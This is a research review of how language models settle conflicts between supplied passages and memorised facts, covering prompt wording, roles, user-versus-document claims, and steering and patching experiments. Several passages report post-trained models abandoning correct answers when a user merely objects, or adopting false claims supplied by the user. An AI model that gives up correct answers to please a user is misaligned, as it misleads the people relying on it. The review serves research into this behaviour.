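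The fall in DeepSeek's rate also overstates how often it went back to answering from memory, because 25.5% of its answers in the conversation matched neither the false sentence nor its earlier answer. If the published rates include these answers in the total, as they appear to, DeepSeek kept its earlier answer on only about 21% of items. For the other four models, 0.7% to 5.9% of answers matched neither.

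At least for GPT-5.5 and Claude, how well known a fact was made more difference in the conversation than in the single message. In the conversation, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 94.6% of questions about the least popular subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular. In the single message, the rates were 99.3% and 98.7%. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts.) Llama followed the false sentence less often on well-known facts in both versions. A test with only the single message would therefore have missed GPT-5.5's greater resistance to false sentences about well-known facts.

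An earlier answer seems to have had the opposite effect in Yao and colleagues' study, making models more likely to abandon what they had memorized. When the claim "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the post-trained models adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When the user made the same claim after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61% to 100%.

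The two second messages differ in meaning, though. "I think the answer is X", coming straight after the model's answer, is a personal disagreement, and the model can respond by giving in to the user. "New source disagrees" reports someone else's claim and asks the question again. The starting points were also far apart, because GPT-5.5 already followed the false sentence on nearly every item and had little room to follow it more. The models and answer formats differed too, so these results don't support a general rule that an earlier answer makes a model more stubborn or more compliant.

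The post-trained models often dropped correct answers even when the objection offered no alternative ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), especially answers in which they had low confidence. The base models mostly kept theirs. Yao and colleagues infer that post-training causes this capitulation. The objection to Fouilhé and colleagues applies here in reverse, because the base models were the ones working in an unfamiliar format. Yao and colleagues had to exclude one of them, OLMo-2, because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The others may have kept their answers partly because they had never learned to treat the second message as a request to reconsider.

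### System prompts and role descriptions

Developers would benefit from knowing whether a passage-only instruction works better in the system prompt than in the user's message. A controlled test would put identical wording in each position and change nothing else. A limited search found no published test of this kind on conflict items, though it could have missed one.

The experiments described above can't settle the matter. Neither Jeripity Venkata nor Yao and colleagues used a system prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues put Llama 2's instruction in the system message only when they also added the rest of the template, so their results can't separate the effect of position from that of format. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a system prompt telling a model to check unverified claims against its own knowledge might give some protection against false documents, but did not test one. The own-knowledge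 instruction that worked well on GPT-5.5 was in the user's message.

In an earlier study, *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models two role descriptions, one meant to push them towards memory and the other towards the passage. The "intuitive" prompt described the model as an "all-knowing and all-powerful expert" and included two instructions not to believe anything in the passage. The "dependent" prompt described it as a minor with no formal education and included an instruction to answer solely from the passage.

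Ying and colleagues scored each model from −1 (always follows the passage) to 1 (always keeps to memory). GPT-4 scored −0.10 without either role, 0.38 with the intuitive role and −0.42 with the dependent role. Llama-2-13B-chat's score changed much less, from −0.46 without either role to −0.24 with the intuitive role and −0.55 with the dependent role. It therefore leaned towards the passage even when the intuitive role described it as an all-knowing expert.

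With the intuitive role, GPT-4 kept a correct memorised answer against a false passage 73% of the time, compared with 50% without it. But when its memorised answer was wrong and the passage was correct, the role lowered its accuracy from 81% to 48%.

These results can't be credited to the roles, because each description also explicitly told the model which source to use. That instruction alone might have produced the same shift, or a larger one. Separating the two effects would require testing one description that says "You are an all-knowing expert" without mentioning the passage, and another that only tells the model to disbelieve the passage.

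### Claims from the user and claims from documents

In a retrieval system, the user may supply false information while the retrieved document is correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, tested what happens when the user and the document disagree. They took passages from SQuAD, replaced the answer in one copy, and had a language model reword that copy so that the two versions differed in more than the answer. One version appeared under the label "CONTEXT", which the prompt described as retrieved information, and the other under "QUERY", together with the user's question.

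The table shows how often each model answered incorrectly, depending on which source supplied the false version. The first figure in each cell is for prompts that began with the database passage, and the second is for prompts that began with the user's passage.

| Model | False version from the database (%) | False version from the user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.4 / 6.8 | 11.6 / 12.4 |
| Gemma | 10.5 / 11.4 | 24.6 / 24.3 |
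| Llama 2 7B | 7.9 / 8.5 | 24.1 / 20.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.2 / 9.7 | 16.1 / 14.7 |
| Mistral | 2.5 / 4.1 | 19.8 / 15.5 |
| Vicuna | 9.7 / 18.6 | 32.8 / 20.1 |

All six models made more errors when the user supplied the false passage. In a separate experiment, Llama 3 8B, the newest model tested, had an error rate of 21.5% when the false passage came from the user and 6.1% when it came from the other source. Still, the models usually answered correctly, whichever source was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the order of the passages is not a significant factor. That is reasonable for most of the models but not for Vicuna, where the gap between the two error rates shrank from 23.1 points to 1.5 when the user's passage came first.

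Li and colleagues call the pattern "authority bias" and attribute it to undue trust in the user as a human. But the user's passage came with the request "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions", while the retrieved passage had only a label, so a model that answered from the user's passage may simply have been doing what the user asked. Researchers could test this by making the request refer to both passages, or to the retrieved one alone.

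Li and colleagues also asked five of the models which of the two passages was more credible, where guessing would be right half the time. When labels showed which passage came from the user, the models were right 48.7% to 59.0% of the time. Without labels, four of them did about equally poorly, but Mistral's score rose from 57.5% to 73.8%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the whole cause. When given only the correct passage, the models answered 87.8% to 93.9% of the questions correctly, so they had trouble choosing between the passages rather than reading them.

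The test provides little evidence about chat roles, because "CONTEXT" and "QUERY" were ordinary words inside the prompt, not separate messages. But Li and colleagues put both answers in every prompt, so the mere appearance of an answer can't explain why the user's passage misled the models more often. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as far towards it as a professor's statement that B was the answer. In tests with a single claim, some of the apparent deference to a user or an expert may therefore come from the answer appearing in the prompt.

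## What an instruction changes inside the model

The experiments so far compare outputs, so they don't show how an instruction changes the answer. "Ignore the context" might stop a model from retrieving the passage answer at all, or the model might still retrieve both the passage answer and the one from memory, and the instruction might affect only which one it gives. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by reading and editing the internal states of open models, most of them small.

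### Residual streams, attention heads and patching

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. By the end of "What is the capital of France?", they must have added everything in the prompt that the answer depends on, including any false capital in the passage and any instruction to ignore it.

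Activation patching tests which of these additions matter. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "London", the copied activations contained information that affects which city the model names. That information might be the city's name or only whether to answer from the prompt or from memory, and a single patch isn't enough to tell which.

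### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

Minder and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions, so any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction. In their simplest example, the passage is "The capital of France is London", the question asks for the capital of France, and the instruction is either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". Most of the passages they used are fluent paragraphs, such as a biography in which the Finn Pasi Rautiainen is an honorary citizen of Tunisia.

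They scored models by pair accuracy, the measure described earlier that requires the right answer under both instructions. For N pairs,

pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [answer under "only listen" = passage answer] × [answer under "ignore" = memorised answer]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction has a pair accuracy of between 80% and 90%, depending on whether its errors fall on the same items.

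Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached about 88% accuracy with ten solved examples in the prompt and about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. The solved examples showed the same passage with both instructions and a different answer for each, so unlike counterfactual demonstrations, they couldn't teach the model simply to copy. Accuracy with solved examples dropped sharply on questions that needed an extra reasoning step. The model did much worse with both methods on arithmetic problems with altered numbers.

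Minder and colleagues also replaced the verbal instruction with a number, "Context weight: 1.00" for the passage and 0 for memory. A model fine-tuned on the numerical weights could also follow the verbal instructions, but a model fine-tuned on the verbal instructions did poorly with the weights. This would be expected if the instruct model already understood "ignore the context" but had to learn what a context weight was. Mistral-7B had the same difficulty, and Gemma-2-9B had it to a lesser degree. A model therefore needs both the ability to choose between sources and the ability to recognise a phrase as an instruction to do so.

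### Where the choice forms

To find where the instruction takes effect in the fine-tuned Llama model, Minder and colleagues patched in attention outputs from another prompt at the final token. The model's 32 layers give over four billion possible sets to patch, so they searched by extending a range of layers until patching it made the other prompt's answer highly probable somewhere in the network. They then trimmed the range from the start and added any later layers that suppressed that answer.

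Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Minder and colleagues then used pairs of prompts with the same instruction but different facts to find where the answers themselves appeared. The passage answer entered the final token's state mainly in layers 24 to 28, well after the instruction had taken effect, while the memorised answer entered mainly in layers 13 to 18. Layer 24 was necessary for both answers, and they suggest that it loads one of them depending on what the earlier layers have written.

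For the passage answer, this order suggests that the model first determines which source to use and then retrieves the answer. The timing is less informative for the memorised answer, because the layers involved overlap with those for the choice of source. A patch from layers 12 to 16 could have transferred "Paris" along with the instruction.

The layout of the prompt also limits what this experiment can show about retrieval. Llama processes text from left to right, so an instruction can't change the model's states at earlier words. Because the instruction came after the passage here, the model processed the passage identically in both versions. An instruction in a system prompt comes before the passage and could change how the model processes it, but these pairs don't test that.

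### Setting the choice by hand

Minder and colleagues then asked whether a single direction in the residual stream encoded the choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, and the point's position along it is one number. They tested this at the final token after layer 16, the last layer in the range they had found.

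1. They ran the prompt with "Ignore the context", which leads to "Paris", and the prompt with "Only listen to the context", which leads to "London". Call the two states h_ignore and h_listen.
2. They picked a candidate direction u, a list of 4,096 numbers scaled to length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ extracts the part of a state that lies along u, and I − P extracts everything else.
3. They replaced only the part along u, giving (I − P)h_ignore + P h_listen, and let the model finish. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted u over many pairs until this replacement made the model give the other prompt's answer.
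4. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along u by hand:

h' = (I − P)h + u c(w)

Here w is the desired source, and c(w) is 6 for the passage and −6 for memory. The model should answer "London" when c = 6 and "Paris" when c = −6. In an invented two-dimensional example with h = (2, 5) and u = (1, 0), setting c to −6 gives (−6, 5), so only the first number changes.

The fine-tuned model achieved 83% pair accuracy this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The direction also worked on the ordinary instruct model, which had never been trained on the task. With no examples, that model reached 73% pair accuracy, well above its result with the written instruction. Setting the direction also beat the written instruction on the base model with ten solved examples. It failed completely on the base model without examples, and had relatively little effect on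 a fine-tuned version of the base model.

Minder and colleagues used the same value, −6, for every question. One fixed number can't contain Paris for one question and Finland for another, so the direction must determine which source the model uses, while the rest of the network supplies the memorised answer.

However, researchers can steer a model along a direction that it doesn't normally use. Written instructions also moved Llama along this direction, which is better evidence that the model uses it. The two instructions produced clearly different positions in versions of the model that did well on the task, but overlapping positions in weak versions. The correlation between this separation and pair accuracy was 0.908. Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and found a usable direction in each, with correlations above 0.87.

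The range of prompts was fairly narrow. All of them used a chat template, even for the base models. The version "without an instruction" still had a system message with a request to answer "considering the provided context", which is a mild hint to use the passage. Steering the model towards the passage worked better when the passage contained the final answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only one step, as in "5+1 = 8", so a model that relies on the passage may still fail to reason from it.

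### What this means for studies that use one prompt

If an instruction sets an internal choice between the passage and memory, other parts of the prompt may set it too. The question-and-answer form for capitals might push Qwen3-14B toward the passage, while "Of course," pushes it toward memory. Heads found with a single template, such as the two that Yu and colleagues identified, might then deliver the answer under the setting that template produces, rather than show a fixed balance between memory and prompt.

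One could also conclude the opposite, because the same direction worked with and without written instructions, in base and post-trained models, and on several question sets. This is evidence of a stable mechanism that researchers could find with many different setups, even if they got different results for how often models follow the passage.

The two readings are compatible if the model represents the choice in the same way across prompts but the value of that representation changes with the prompt. Individual heads should then appear to change roles from prompt to prompt, and one direction should keep its meaning.

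### Heads that switch roles

Earlier researchers thought that conflicts arise between distinct kinds of head. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* located both kinds in the later layers and reported that its method of removing one kind also worked on new question formats. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested whether heads keep these roles when the passage changes. The researchers removed parts of a small Gemma model one at a time as it answered questions about capitals. The prompt contained no conflict, a one-sentence conflict or a fluent passage supporting the false answer.

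One head in layer 9 shows the kind of reversal mentioned earlier. Removing it raised the probability of the passage answer by 0.13 with the one-sentence conflict and lowered it by 0.17 with the fluent passage. A head whose removal helps the passage answer would normally be called a memory head, but the paper counts this one among the context heads. The label doesn't affect the reversal. Removing a whole layer never helped the memorised answer in all three conditions, and removing an attention module did so for only six modules.

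Removing several heads together could also reduce the benefit, even when removing each one alone helped. With fluent passages, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 in the original model. The probability rose to 0.12 when the researchers removed the best head and 0.24 when they removed the best three, but was only 0.14 when they removed ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so a head that was harmful in the original model may be useful in the edited one.

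The paper includes a small mathematical model in which one attention head performs both jobs. It can copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, or it can recall a fact about the subject. The head's attention to the copied word grows with exp(C₁) and its attention to the subject with exp(C₂), while C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it promotes the resulting answers. It copies when

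exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

and recalls the fact when the inequality is reversed. The researchers prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. They add that the four values should vary from one input to another in a real model, which would allow the wording of a prompt to tip the balance.

Role switching therefore counts against some heads always promoting the memorized answer and others always promoting the prompt's answer. It is compatible with a shared choice direction, because a head whose output depends on an earlier choice would look like a memory head after one choice and a context head after the other. Minder and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for layer 24. The Gemma experiment changed the passage, not the instruction, so it can't show that instructions cause the switching.

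The same paper has evidence on whether a passage prevents a model from retrieving its memorised answer. The researchers compared two ways of restoring that answer: instructing the model to use its own knowledge, and editing a few of its attention heads. They selected the heads using only four examples and kept those that helped across all the conditions. To stop the edits from interfering with one another, they ran the model once to record the heads' outputs, then ran it again and added scaled copies of those outputs. The table shows how often the model gave the correct memorised answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

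| Model and prompt | No help (%) | Own-knowledge instruction (%) | Edited heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one-sentence conflict | 11.3 | 29.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemma, fluent false passage | 0.2 | 10.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, one-sentence conflict | 25.9 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, fluent false passage | 0.2 | 19.8 | 83.0 |

With no conflict in the prompt, Gemma answered 78.1% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 answered 82.5%. The edit therefore recovered nearly all the answers the models had memorised, even when the passage had suppressed them almost completely. The written instruction mostly failed to recover them. In Llama 3 8B especially, the instruction worked much better with one-sentence conflicts, where it raised memorised answers from 11.0% to 70.1%, than with fluent passages, where it raised them only from 0.4% to 3.7%. All of these are base models, so the same instruction might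 do better on a post-trained model.

The results are also relevant to the claim that the older method works across formats. With 200 examples for choosing heads, the method recovered the memorised answer in Llama 2 on 82.0% of items with one-sentence conflicts but on only 54.5% with fluent passages. Heads chosen using one kind of prompt worked less reliably with the other.

### Decoding the answers layer by layer

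Fouilhé and colleagues looked at the timing in all 31 of their models with a simpler tool, the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after each layer and applies the conversion to word probabilities that the model normally performs only at the end. This shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. For each layer, they calculated

gap = log P(passage answer) − log P(memorised answer)

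using the first token of each city and averaging over 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the gap became large only in the second half of the network. They tested ordinary and negated statements, each with and without the paragraph about plant cells.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the early choice in Llama, because the two methods detect different things. The logit lens can detect a city once the model represents it in a form close to the final output, but it would miss a signal that means "use the passage" and names no city. If the model made the choice in layers 12 to 16 and produced the passage answer after layer 24, the logit lens would show the kind of late separation it found. The results fit this account but don't confirm it, since Fouilhé and colleagues didn't look for a choice signal.

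From their behavioural results, they conclude that arbitration between memory and prompt is "not a stable, model-level property". This fairly describes how often a model gives each answer, but it doesn't rule out a stable internal mechanism, because a prompt could change the output by changing the value along the same internal direction. Their layer-by-layer test used only the question-and-answer template, so it didn't compare the internal states behind the largest swings in behaviour.

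### Whether a direction survives a change of prompt

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) tests this more directly, using a direction found without instructions. To find it, the researchers averaged a model's internal states for questions alone and subtracted the average for the same questions preceded by a false passage. They then added multiples of this direction to new states. A direction learned from one-sentence conflicts also changed answers when the passages were fluent, although the same switch from single sentences to fluent passages had reversed some heads in Gemma. The researchers also applied a direction learned from altered Natural Questions passages to four other collections, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

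| Test set | Memorised answers, before and after steering to memory (%) | Passage or prompt answers, before and after steering to the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8 / 83.9 | 81.4 / 90.8 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 / 60.0 | 27.0 / 34.1 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 / 75.4 | 30.0 / 53.3 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 / 38.9 | 60.0 / 60.7 |

Steering had an effect of the same sign everywhere, which supports a stable mechanism, but the size of the effect ranged from 68 points to less than one. Some of the gains may also be smaller than they appear, because steering can reduce the number of valid outputs, which a separate table reports for each steering strength. On MemoTrap, which asks the model to give familiar phrases a different ending, memorised answers rose from 67.0% to 85.6% while valid outputs fell from 624 to 465. If the percentages count only valid outputs, the number of memorised answers fell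 from about 418 to 398.

It is also uncertain whether this direction represents a choice between sources. The researchers built comparison directions from passages that agreed with the model and from irrelevant passages, neither of which involves a conflict. On ParaConflict, their main direction raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the one from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%, about four-fifths of the gain. Much of the effect may therefore come from making the model's state resemble one in which no passage is present. The main direction comes from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, before the layers where Minder and colleagues found the choice. The paper compares how well the two methods steer the model, but this doesn't establish that they found the same thing. It describes its direction as a useful control and not a complete mechanism.

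Steering may also be easier in one direction than the other. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) tested three models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. In its main results, the steering from copying to recall was ten times as strong as the steering from recall to copying. At those strengths, steering toward recall succeeded on at most 66% of PopQA items in Gemma-2-2B, and steering toward copying succeeded on 34%. The recall test also used authoritative false passages while the copying test used vague ones, so the difference can't be attributed to direction alone.

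*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that wording matters inside the model. The paper studies software that stores facts from earlier conversations for later use. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same facts and questions in two forms, one with a "MEMORY" heading and a system prompt about stored memories, and the other with the facts as ordinary context. For each form, they derived a direction inside the model by comparing prompts with and without the facts. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.736, where 1 means identical. Directions from two random halves of the memory prompts had a cosine of 0.942, so chance variation alone doesn't explain the difference between the two forms.

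When Mao and colleagues pushed the model along the memory direction, the same edit had opposite effects on the same facts, depending on the form of the prompt. On a logarithmic scale, the model's preference for the supplied answer fell by 2.30 with memory prompts and rose by 1.02 with ordinary context. They call the increase the wrong sign, but by their own definition a positive push should raise the preference, so the decrease is the unexpected result.

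This is a serious problem for any claim that one direction controls how the model uses every kind of supplied text, although it doesn't directly test the direction found by Minder and colleagues. Mao and colleagues edited ten features, most of them around layer 34 of 36, where the model may already have chosen a source and be preparing its answer. The system prompt and the heading changed together, so either could be responsible.

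None of these studies applied a choice direction to the five templates for capitals, where the swings in behaviour are largest. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could find a direction with the question-and-answer template, measure each model's position along it under the other four, and then set the position by hand. If "Of course," moved Qwen3-14B towards memory along that direction, and moving it back restored the passage answer, a single mechanism with different settings could explain most of the swing. If the positions hardly differed, the wording would have to work in some other way, perhaps by making one of the answers easier to retrieve.

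## Which conclusions hold when the prompt changes

Knowledge-conflict tests can support four kinds of claim, and changing the prompt affects them differently.

- Level: "this model follows the passage 98% of the time."
- Ranking: "this model follows passages more often than that one."
- Direction of an effect: "models resist a false passage more when the fact is well known."
- Mechanism: "the model chooses its source in the middle layers."

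Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers went from 0.0% to 95.0% when the prompt changed, so a level means little without the prompt that produced it. Claims of the other three kinds could still hold when levels change.

Let r(m, i, p) be the probability that model m gives the passage answer to item i under prompt p. The passage-following rate is the average over N items:

R(m, p) = (1/N) × Σ r(m, i, p)

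Suppose a change of prompt shifts every model by the same amount, so that R(m, p) = A(m) + B(p). The difference between two models is then

R(m₁, p) − R(m₂, p) = A(m₁) − A(m₂)

If a model's rate is the sum of a model term, A(m), and a prompt term, the prompt term cancels when two models are compared under the same prompt, so their ranking is the same under every prompt. But if models react differently to the prompt, the rate also includes an interaction term, C(m, p). The difference between the models is then A(m₁) − A(m₂) plus C(m₁, p) − C(m₂, p), and the ranking reverses if the second difference is opposite in sign to the first and larger in magnitude.

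### Rankings that reverse

The experiments by Jeripity Venkata include a clear reversal. The table gives the published passage-following rates for two models under five prompts.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence alone | 97.6% | 96.0% | +1.6 |
| After "You said X" | 97.1% | 80.2% | +16.9 |
| After its own answer in an earlier turn | 96.0% | 53.4% | +42.6 |
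| Passage-only instruction | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Own-knowledge instruction | 11.8% | 70.8% | −59.0 |

Gemini's rate fell by 84.2 points from the earlier-turn prompt to the own-knowledge instruction. DeepSeek's published rate, which started too low to fall that far, rose by 17.4 points.

That rise comes from the scoring, since only the own-knowledge rates seem to exclude answers that matched neither source. Excluding those answers from both sets of rates gives DeepSeek about 72% after an earlier answer and 71% with the own-knowledge instruction. The reversal remains if every answer is counted.

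The order of other models in the study also changed with the prompt. After an earlier answer, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all followed the false sentence more often than Llama and DeepSeek did. Under the own-knowledge instruction, all three followed it less often than those two. The study therefore gives no single ranking of how much the models rely on documents. The earlier-turn prompt measures what a model does when it is free to choose, while the own-knowledge prompt also measures whether it knows the fact and follows instructions.

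Even the order of the passages can change how models rank. Xie and colleagues gave models two passages about each PopQA question, one for the memorised answer and one for a false answer. When the passage supporting the memorised answer came first, Llama2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3%, the lowest of four models. When the false passage came first, its ratio was 82.8%, the highest. GPT-4's ratio barely changed, from 60.9% to 62.7%. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, the order made little difference to Llama2-7B (84.0% and 86.2%), so the effect of a prompt change can depend on the questions as well as the model.

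### Fluent passages that support the false answer

Fluent supporting text made all 31 models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues follow a false claim more often. They replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the claim, using 2,146 items covering six kinds of fact. The share of answers that followed the passage rose by a median of 19 points, with a range of 1 to 57, so the direction of the effect was far more consistent than its size.

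They used raw text without an instruction, and they don't report repeating this test with their other question templates. But Xie and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with an instruction and multiple-choice answers.

Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding check, because they added supporting reasons to the same plausible passages under opposite instructions. If the reasons increase reliance on the passage, accuracy should rise when the model must use the passage and fall when it must ignore it. When told to use only the passage, four of the five open models became more accurate, and the accuracy of the fifth, OLMo2-7B, fell by less than two points. When told to use their own knowledge, all five became less accurate. Mistral-7B also showed both effects with weak, neutral and strong wording.

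The cause of the effect is less certain than its direction. A fluent passage is longer than a single sentence and may name the false answer several times. Repeating the false sentence had a large effect on the Pythia models, and so did the paragraph about plant cells. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the plant-cell paragraph lowered passage answers in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, but repetition remains a possible cause. A fluent control passage that named the false answer equally often without arguing for it would help to separate the effect of repetition from that of argument.

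The effect of the plant-cell paragraph also depended on the question. With the possessive template ("Poland's capital is"), the Pythia models mostly gave the memorised capital without the paragraph but favoured the false one when it was added. With "Of course," the larger models mostly kept the memorised capital. A claim that irrelevant text increases or decreases reliance on the prompt therefore has to specify both the model and the question.

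### Well-known facts

Jeripity Venkata sorted the PopQA questions by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The least popular third had 27 to 373 views, and the most popular third had 2,893 to 492,490. Each cell shows the passage-following rate for the least popular third, followed by the rate for the most popular third.

| Model | False sentence alone (%) | After an earlier answer (%) | Own-knowledge instruction (%) |
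|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

Popularity made every model more resistant under both the earlier-turn prompt and the own-knowledge instruction, although the difference for Gemini under the earlier-turn prompt was tiny. The own-knowledge results for the three commercial models rest on very few answers. With about 33 questions in each group, 11.8% is four answers and 3.0% is one. The agreement across models is therefore stronger evidence than any one of these three differences.

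Under the passage-only instruction, the pattern disappeared because the models followed nearly every false sentence. Popularity may still have mattered, because a prompt that pushes the rate of following the passage close to 100% can make an effect too small to detect. Suppose the odds of following the passage are always five times lower for well-known facts than for obscure ones. If the rate for obscure facts is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and dividing them by five gives a rate of 64% for well-known facts. If the rate for obscure facts is 99.9%, the same division gives 99.5%. The difference is 26 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and a test with 100 questions would almost certainly miss the smaller one.

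A similar problem may affect Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that the effect of frequency disappears in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. In 17 of their 31 models, but not in these two, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in text. The researchers suggest that heavily trained models store even rare facts well, or that their measure of word frequency doesn't match the models' training data. But they tested frequency with the question-and-answer template, under which these two models rarely gave the memorised capital. Repeating the test with the bare template, under which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 71.0% of the time, would show whether the effect is really absent.

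Other measures of how strongly a model favours an answer show the same pattern. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered documents on six subjects, including drug doses and Olympic records. On all six, models adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer beforehand. Xie and colleagues found that when GPT-4 saw evidence for both the memorised answer and a conflicting one, it kept the memorised answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions.

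Popularity could partly be a proxy for whether the model knows the fact. Jeripity Venkata didn't remove questions that the models answered wrongly without a passage, and the main analysis doesn't control for this. After "You said X", Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of questions it had originally answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. So the evidence better supports the claim that models follow false sentences less often when they know the fact well than the claim that popularity has a separate effect.

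Studies disagree on how the popularity of the false answer relates to whether models adopt it. On questions close to the training data, Longpre and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a substituted name if it was famous. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for capitals, where models gave the memorised answer more often when the false city was more common. The two studies differ in their models, kinds of fact and prompts, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

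### Model size and what larger models know

Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models gave more memorised answers, with a correlation of 0.53 between model size and memorised answers across all 31 models and six kinds of fact. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) reports both that larger models give more memorised answers and that they update their answers more readily, although these findings at first seem to conflict.

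Its size comparison used four InstructGPT models, OpenAI's early instruction-trained models, with 0.3 to 175 billion parameters. The memorisation ratio generally fell with size on questions that each model could answer without a passage, but rose with size on the full set of questions. The models and prompts were the same, so the choice of questions caused the difference. The fall on known questions appeared both with and without the paper's improved prompts.

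The share of all items on which a model gives the memorised answer is roughly

share of memorised answers = K × S

where K is the share of facts it knows and S is how often it keeps a known answer when a passage contradicts it. Suppose a small model knows 10% of the facts and keeps 60% of those answers, while a large one knows 70% and keeps 30%. The large model gives memorised answers on 21% of all items and the small one on only 6%, although the large model gives way more readily on any fact it knows.

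This probably explains much of the correlation that Fouilhé and colleagues found, because they kept all items in their main test. Without a conflicting statement, recall rose from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest. Capitals are a better test of resistance, since models with 1.4 billion parameters or more could recall at least 85% of them. The correlation on capitals was still 0.48 across all 31 models, but it ranged by family from 0.14 for the six post-trained Qwen3 models to 1.00 for GPT-2 and each version of Ministral-3, which had only three or four models each. The question-and-answer template may have hidden a trend in these Qwen3 models too, because it left some of them with almost no memorised answers.

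Longpre and colleagues also found more memorisation in larger models. The memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions from the training set and on questions with familiar answers. They selected questions that each model had answered correctly, but the model had been given the original passage when it answered. It could have taken the answers from the passage, so a larger model may again have memorised more of them.

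Differences in what models know don't explain every disagreement between studies. Xie and colleagues tested only items whose answers the models firmly remembered, and still found that Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept to those answers more than their smaller versions did when the false passage was a name swap. The InstructGPT comparison also used name swaps and known facts but found the opposite. The studies differ in model family, answer format and instruction, and filtering for known facts left only 121 and 132 questions for the two smallest InstructGPT models. Larger models know more facts that a passage can contradict, but whether they hold on to a known fact more firmly remains open.

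### Stubborn models in 2021 and receptive models in 2023

The best-known disagreement in this field is between Longpre and colleagues, who found that models relied too heavily on memory, and Xie and colleagues, who found them highly receptive to evidence that contradicted their memory. In Jeripity Venkata's summary, 47% of answers came from memory in the first paper and 96% came from the passage in the second. Comparing these two figures directly makes the experiments look more alike than they were.

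| | Longpre and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | T5 (60 million to 11 billion parameters) and RoBERTa | Eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Llama2-70B |
| Training for the test | Question-answering examples with passages | None |
| Instruction | None | Use the given information "and your knowledge" |
| False passage | A Wikipedia or news text with the answer swapped | A text by the tested model with the answer swapped, or a new one by ChatGPT |
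| Answer | Free text (T5) or words copied from the passage (RoBERTa) | A choice of memorised answer, passage answer or "Uncertain" |

Longpre and colleagues found that reliance on memorised answers varied with the question and the model. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on its training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. The ratio was only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. RoBERTa, which has to copy its answer from the passage, had negligible ratios.

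The T5 models' results also depended on how they were trained. The models relied more on memory when trained with less relevant passages, and less when the training passages always contained the answer. Adding altered passages to the training set cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. The training examples had taught the models how far to trust a passage without any written instruction, much as demonstrations do in a prompt.

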